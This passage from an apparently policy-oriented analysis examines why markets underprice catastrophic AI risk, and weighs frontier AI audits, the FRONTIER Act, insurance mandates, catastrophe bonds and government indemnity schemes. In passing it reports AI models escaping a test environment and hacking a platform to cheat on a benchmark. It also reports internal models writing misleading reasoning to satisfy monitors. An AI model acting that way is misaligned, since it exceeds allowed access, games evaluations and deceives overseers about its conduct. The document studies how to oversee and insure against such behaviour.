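A public ranking of customer-service agents would help the bank, because the bank loses money when its agent makes mistakes. It would do little for a hospital that has to close because a criminal used the same underlying model to plan a cyberattack. The worst risks from powerful models, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the model's developer. (The developers here are the companies called model providers in earlier sections.)

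### Why the bank's demands are not enough

A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions has little reason to pay for a safeguard against biological misuse. Its customers ask about fees, and a filter for dangerous biology questions does not make the answers more accurate. A filter against cyberattacks might even make the service slightly worse, for example by blocking an explanation of how card fraud works.

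The hospital, unlike the bank, has no contract through which it could demand safeguards. Potential victims also have little reason to organise in advance. If misuse of a model caused $1 billion of expected harm a year, spread evenly over 100 million people, each person's expected loss would be only $10 a year.

Some harms involve no customer. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that several of its models, including an unreleased one, had escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal benchmark, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Customers could not have prevented this by testing OpenAI's products more carefully, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests.

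The bank's interests partly overlap with public safety. The bank wants an agent that stays within its permissions, ignores instructions hidden in messages and reports honestly on what it did. A model that does these things should also be easier to control. The overlap is smallest for deliberate misuse, where the model does exactly what a paying user asks.

A disaster can also cost far more than the developer owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is at most $50 million. The table adds two precautions. (All these figures are illustrative.)

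| | Expected harm a year | Developer's maximum expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $1 billion | $50 million |
| A precaution that halves the chance of disaster | $500 million | $25 million |
| A precaution that limits the damage to $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

If the first precaution cost $200 million a year, its benefit to society would far exceed its cost, but the developer would save only $25 million and so lose money on it. The second precaution prevents more harm than the first but saves the developer nothing, because a $100 billion claim would still bankrupt it. The law therefore gives such a developer no financial reason to make a disaster smaller unless it can get the damage below $50 billion.

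This is only the financial incentive. The people who run AI companies presumably do not want to cause a catastrophe, regardless of their legal liability. A richer developer also has more to lose. If it had $500 billion in assets, its expected liability could be as high as $500 million, and the $200 million precaution would reduce that by $250 million.

A third problem is that one fault can harm many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them should expect one claim a year, and the chance of more than five is about 0.06%. If a single fault in a shared model would cause all the losses, the insurer will probably pay nothing for centuries and then owe $10 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second,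 which gives it a strong reason to exclude faults in the underlying model.

Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare this to the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Most companies that lost business in such a slowdown could not sue the AI developer.

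### Do buyers reward safer models?

Optimists argue that developers can compete to be the safest. If a careful developer wins customers, its rivals will have to copy its precautions to win them back, and standards will rise across the industry. This works only if the careful developer is at the frontier, since few people will buy a safe model that is much less useful than a risky one. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) described how Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, believing that they had to build advanced models themselves to lead on safety.

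Buyers would find it easier to reward safety if they could compare models. Suppose a tester published how often AI agents cheat on tasks, and one model cheated in 1% of runs and another in 60%. (These figures are illustrative.)

The bank should care about such results, because an agent that cheats might mark a complaint as resolved without reading it. But an agent that never cheats could still help a user plan a cyberattack, so buyers could reward good results on the test without making misuse less likely.

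A precaution that mainly protects strangers is harder to sell. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new model would score 90%. The developer removes cyberattack material from the new model's training, which lowers its score to 80%. This gives up a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can retrain it and perhaps restore some of what the developer removed.

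Even strong sales of that model would show only that the developer could afford a modest precaution, not that buyers wanted one. A bank's security team might well prefer the version better at finding weaknesses.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether buyers pay more for a safer model. A researcher could compare how sales of models with similar prices and abilities change after their safety results are published. Share prices are a poor substitute for sales data because the reason for a change can be unclear. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price on the day in November when Axios reported safety concerns among Anthropic staff, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. Investors might have been worried about danger, slower releases or something else.

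Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources are anonymous and may not be typical of the staff, but they are close to the decisions.

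The companies' replies give some support to the optimistic view. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen its security. A developer that cared only about this quarter's sales would probably not have accepted that delay.

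Their leaders have also asked for limits that would bind their competitors, which suggests that holding back alone is expensive. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in November for "common limits" across the industry, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written in September that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, Freedom Bunker reports. If customers rewarded restraint well enough, neither company would need its rivals to show any. (A sceptic could add that common limits might also protect the companies already in the lead.)

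Suppose each of two developers could halve the 1-in-1,000 risk in the earlier example by delaying its next model three months for more safety work. A developer that waits alone loses $2 billion in profit, so neither will want to do so. If both wait, each loses $300 million and saves only $25 million in expected liability, although it also spares the public $500 million in expected harm. An agreement to wait would therefore hold only if the developers cared about more than money or somebody enforced it.

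Some staff have suggested keeping the strongest models for internal use. That would prevent misuse by customers, but it would also remove any pressure from customers, since the company would have no sales of those models to lose. As Anthropic told Axios, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Someone outside the company would need another way to find out what it was doing.

### Auditing the whole developer

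Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing for this purpose. They define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditors would also assess the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as a general-purpose one no more than a year behind the best.

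The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An AIUC-1 audit covers one agent and its controls, whereas these auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions. Such an audit could have covered the environment that OpenAI's models escaped from, even though no customer used it.

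Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly vouch only for a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
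- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The levels make it harder for a developer to advertise a light check as a thorough one. But even at the recommended levels, a developer or a model might be able to mislead auditors. Axios's sources said that some internal models had written misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. An auditor who relied on those explanations could reach the wrong conclusion even if the company had been honest.

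Audit findings would carry conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held. For example, a finding that a model cannot help much with biological weapons might lapse when the developer gives the model new tools. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review again after major releases or incidents, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

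Brundage and colleagues doubt that these audits will become common and stay rigorous without outside help. Developers give outsiders access mostly through private contracts, and can strongly influence when an audit happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. A developer that expects a bad result can therefore narrow the questions or keep the report to itself. More demand from customers would not necessarily fix this, because a customer who only wants a badge will accept the easiest audit.

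They therefore recommend changing the incentives. Governments would require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and require frontier developers that sell to them to have insurance that explicitly covers AI. A government-approved non-profit would supervise the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States, and could withdraw their accreditation. They also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the company being audited.

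Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that promote or sell assurance, including AIUC and Fathom, so they could benefit if governments took this advice. Their description of how little outsiders can see is still persuasive, and it also counts against any voluntary audit scheme.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require some of these audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

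| Tier | Which companies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, register, and get a yearly audit of compliance with the plan |
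| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the precautions are adequate |

As the Foundation for American Innovation notes, only the top tier has to show that its precautions are good enough. A large developer could write an undemanding plan, follow it and pass the audit, though federal rules would set minimum requirements for the plan.

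The bill covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must come from a model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaping control. The hypothetical bank's wrong refunds are far below this threshold. The bill does cover models that developers use only internally, over which customers have no influence.

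The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also addresses some of the conflicts of interest found in other audits. A large developer pays its compliance auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. For the very large developers, the verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and a new official in the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold it from the official. The official can order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, somewhat like the surprise rechecks in Gujarat. However, the developer still chooses its verifier and could later switch to a more lenient one.

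The verifiers would have to judge whether a model's precautions are enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and $1 billion of expected harm. Under a literal reading of the test, it would pass even if the developer refused a $200 million precaution that would prevent $500 million of that harm. That refusal would look negligent under the Hand formula. Regulators could add a stricter requirement, but the bill's definition does not contain one.

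The bill also gives the verifier little power to insist on repairs. A developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations. If it does not reply, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or up to $365 million a year, which is more than the illustrative precaution costs. But the section on verification sets no penalty for a developer that replies and then does too little. The Commerce Department could require corrective action by regulation, and it could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

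The verifiers themselves could be sued over a catastrophe only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The case for this protection is that no auditor could pay a trillion-dollar claim, so few firms would enter the market without it. But a verifier that made a careless mistake would mainly risk losing its licence. Capping liability at, say, $100 million might have given verifiers more reason to be careful while keeping claims small enough to insure.

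The bill would mostly produce information and let the government intervene in an emergency. It would not require developers to carry insurance or pay victims. Its summary says that it preserves generally applicable laws, which seems to include ordinary negligence claims.

The bill has not become law, and its text may change. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, sought new language on containing models and a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills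 Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require more incident reporting, as well as audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee by then, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

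The hardest dispute is over state law. The July bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers over catastrophic risk. It targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte wants one national standard, while more than 200 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress in June opposing similar terms in an earlier draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than its own rules.

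### Insurance without liability

LawAI prefers an insurance mandate to hired verifiers, but liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Weil and Arnold argue in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance therefore cannot make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable for it.

Suppose a law required the illustrative developer to carry $20 billion of cover. At a 1-in-1,000 risk, the insurer would expect to pay $20 million a year if victims always won. If legal gaps let them win only a quarter of the time, it would expect to pay $5 million. If a safe harbour protected the developer completely, the insurer would expect to pay nothing, and the compulsory insurance would cost little more than the paperwork. The premium would fall from one case to the next even though the model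 was equally dangerous in all three.

Weil and Arnold make a similar argument about audits. They point out that scientists have understood climate change reasonably well for decades, but this knowledge alone gave fossil fuel companies no reason to cut emissions. A carbon price would charge them for the damage, and liability could do the same for AI developers. Liability would also reward precautions that no regulator had thought of, whereas a safe harbour removes much of the reason to take precautions beyond those it lists.

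The comparison with a carbon price is imperfect, because a company pays a carbon price while it pollutes but pays damages only after the harm, and only if victims can prove who caused it. Weil and Arnold expect that it will usually be possible to trace harm to a particular AI system. This is plausible for a developer's own agent, which leaves logs, but less so for an anonymous attacker who used a modified open-weight model. Liability alone also cannot make the developer in the earlier example pay for $1 trillion in damage when it owns only $50 billion.

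### Four ways to pay for a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, government backstops, a mutual insurer for AI developers and new liability rules for the largest AI risks. These four arrangements differ in how much money they would provide after a disaster and whether they would make one less likely.

| Arrangement | Money after a $1 trillion disaster | Effect on the developer's care |
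|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Probably tens of billions of dollars | Could be strong, if the mutual can inspect its members |
| Catastrophe bonds | Up to $500 million at first | Weak at that size |
| Government backstop | Potentially most of the loss | Weakens it, unless the developer pays a fee based on risk |
| Stricter liability | The developer's assets and insurance | Strong for losses it can afford, weak beyond them |

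In a mutual, developers would insure each other, so each would have a reason to want the others to be careful. The mutual's inspectors could also see confidential information that rivals would not show each other directly. But a mutual would have few potential members. If five developers each had $50 billion and pledged everything they owned, they could cover only a quarter of the illustrative $1 trillion. Members might also agree to be lenient, since strict rules would slow them all down.

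AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version of catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the investors would lose their money and it would go towards the damage. Because the money would already be set aside, compensation for victims would not depend on the developer staying in business.

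The proposal assumes an expected yearly loss of 2% of the money invested. Investors would want that 2% back, plus another four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk, for a total of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.05% of $1 trillion. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still be at most 0.5% of $1 trillion.

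A developer's payments would rise or fall with an independent safety index, to encourage safety. With $100 million of cover each, a developer paying 10% of that amount would save $4 million a year compared with one paying 14%. That saving might pay for a few more tests, but not for the $200 million precaution.

The bonds also need a clear trigger. A court award of damages would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to computers, would allow faster payment, but the event might turn out to be harmless. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments over blame, but a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a rival's carelessness. An AI disaster would probably also lower the price of technology shares, so investors might demand a higher return for the risk of losing money on both at once. A failure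 to sell the bonds at a plausible price would still be a useful warning about the risk.

A government backstop could provide far more money. It could also keep insurers in the market after a disaster, which would limit the wider economic damage. Governments may end up paying anyway, because they can hardly promise to abandon the victims of a catastrophe or let a vital industry collapse. But as with Allen's proposed backstop, the prospect of a free rescue could make developers less careful.

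To avoid this, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers above a certain scale be required to join a government indemnity scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. In the American nuclear scheme, fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. Risk-based fees would give AI developers an incentive to take precautions. If the illustrative developer paid $1 billion a year, equal to its expected harm, the $200 million precaution would cut its fee by $500 million, so the developer would save money by buying it.

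The fee, and so the developer's incentive to reduce the risk, then depends on the government's estimate of that risk. If the government put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $100 million, and halving the risk would save the developer only $50 million. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and earns more for an answer that proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group expects 10% of experts to put the risk above 1 in 1,000 but 30% do, those 30% would get a bonus. In theory, an expert who believes that most of the others are honest does best by being honest too.

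Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee and heavily fining developers that collude. Some experiments support the method, but Trout acknowledges that it needs more tests. Its theory concerns whether experts report their beliefs honestly, and even honest experts could all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

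Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which developers otherwise have an incentive to leave to each other. The government would add more money to projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing.

Liability reform could work alongside any of these. Trout favours strict liability for developers alone, which would keep the bank and its vendor out of lawsuits over catastrophes and concentrate the incentive to prevent them on the company best able to do so. Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to hold developers responsible for risking harms too large for their assets to cover. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked an uninsurable one, so that it paid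 for that risk while it was still solvent.

In the illustrative case, those damages would have to make up for $950 million a year of expected harm that the developer does not expect to pay for. Courts could charge $950 million each time if a revealing accident happened about once a year, but they would have to charge $47.5 billion if one happened only every 50 years, which would itself nearly bankrupt the developer. Trout adds that such damages might be unconstitutional, that juries would estimate the risk inconsistently, and that developers might spend the money on better lawyers.

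These arrangements cannot cover some disasters. If an AI system killed most of humanity, no court would be left to award damages, and no government or investor would be left to pay them. Only costs and limits that apply before such a disaster, such as Trout's fee on each training run or an order to stop using a model, can affect what a developer does about that risk.
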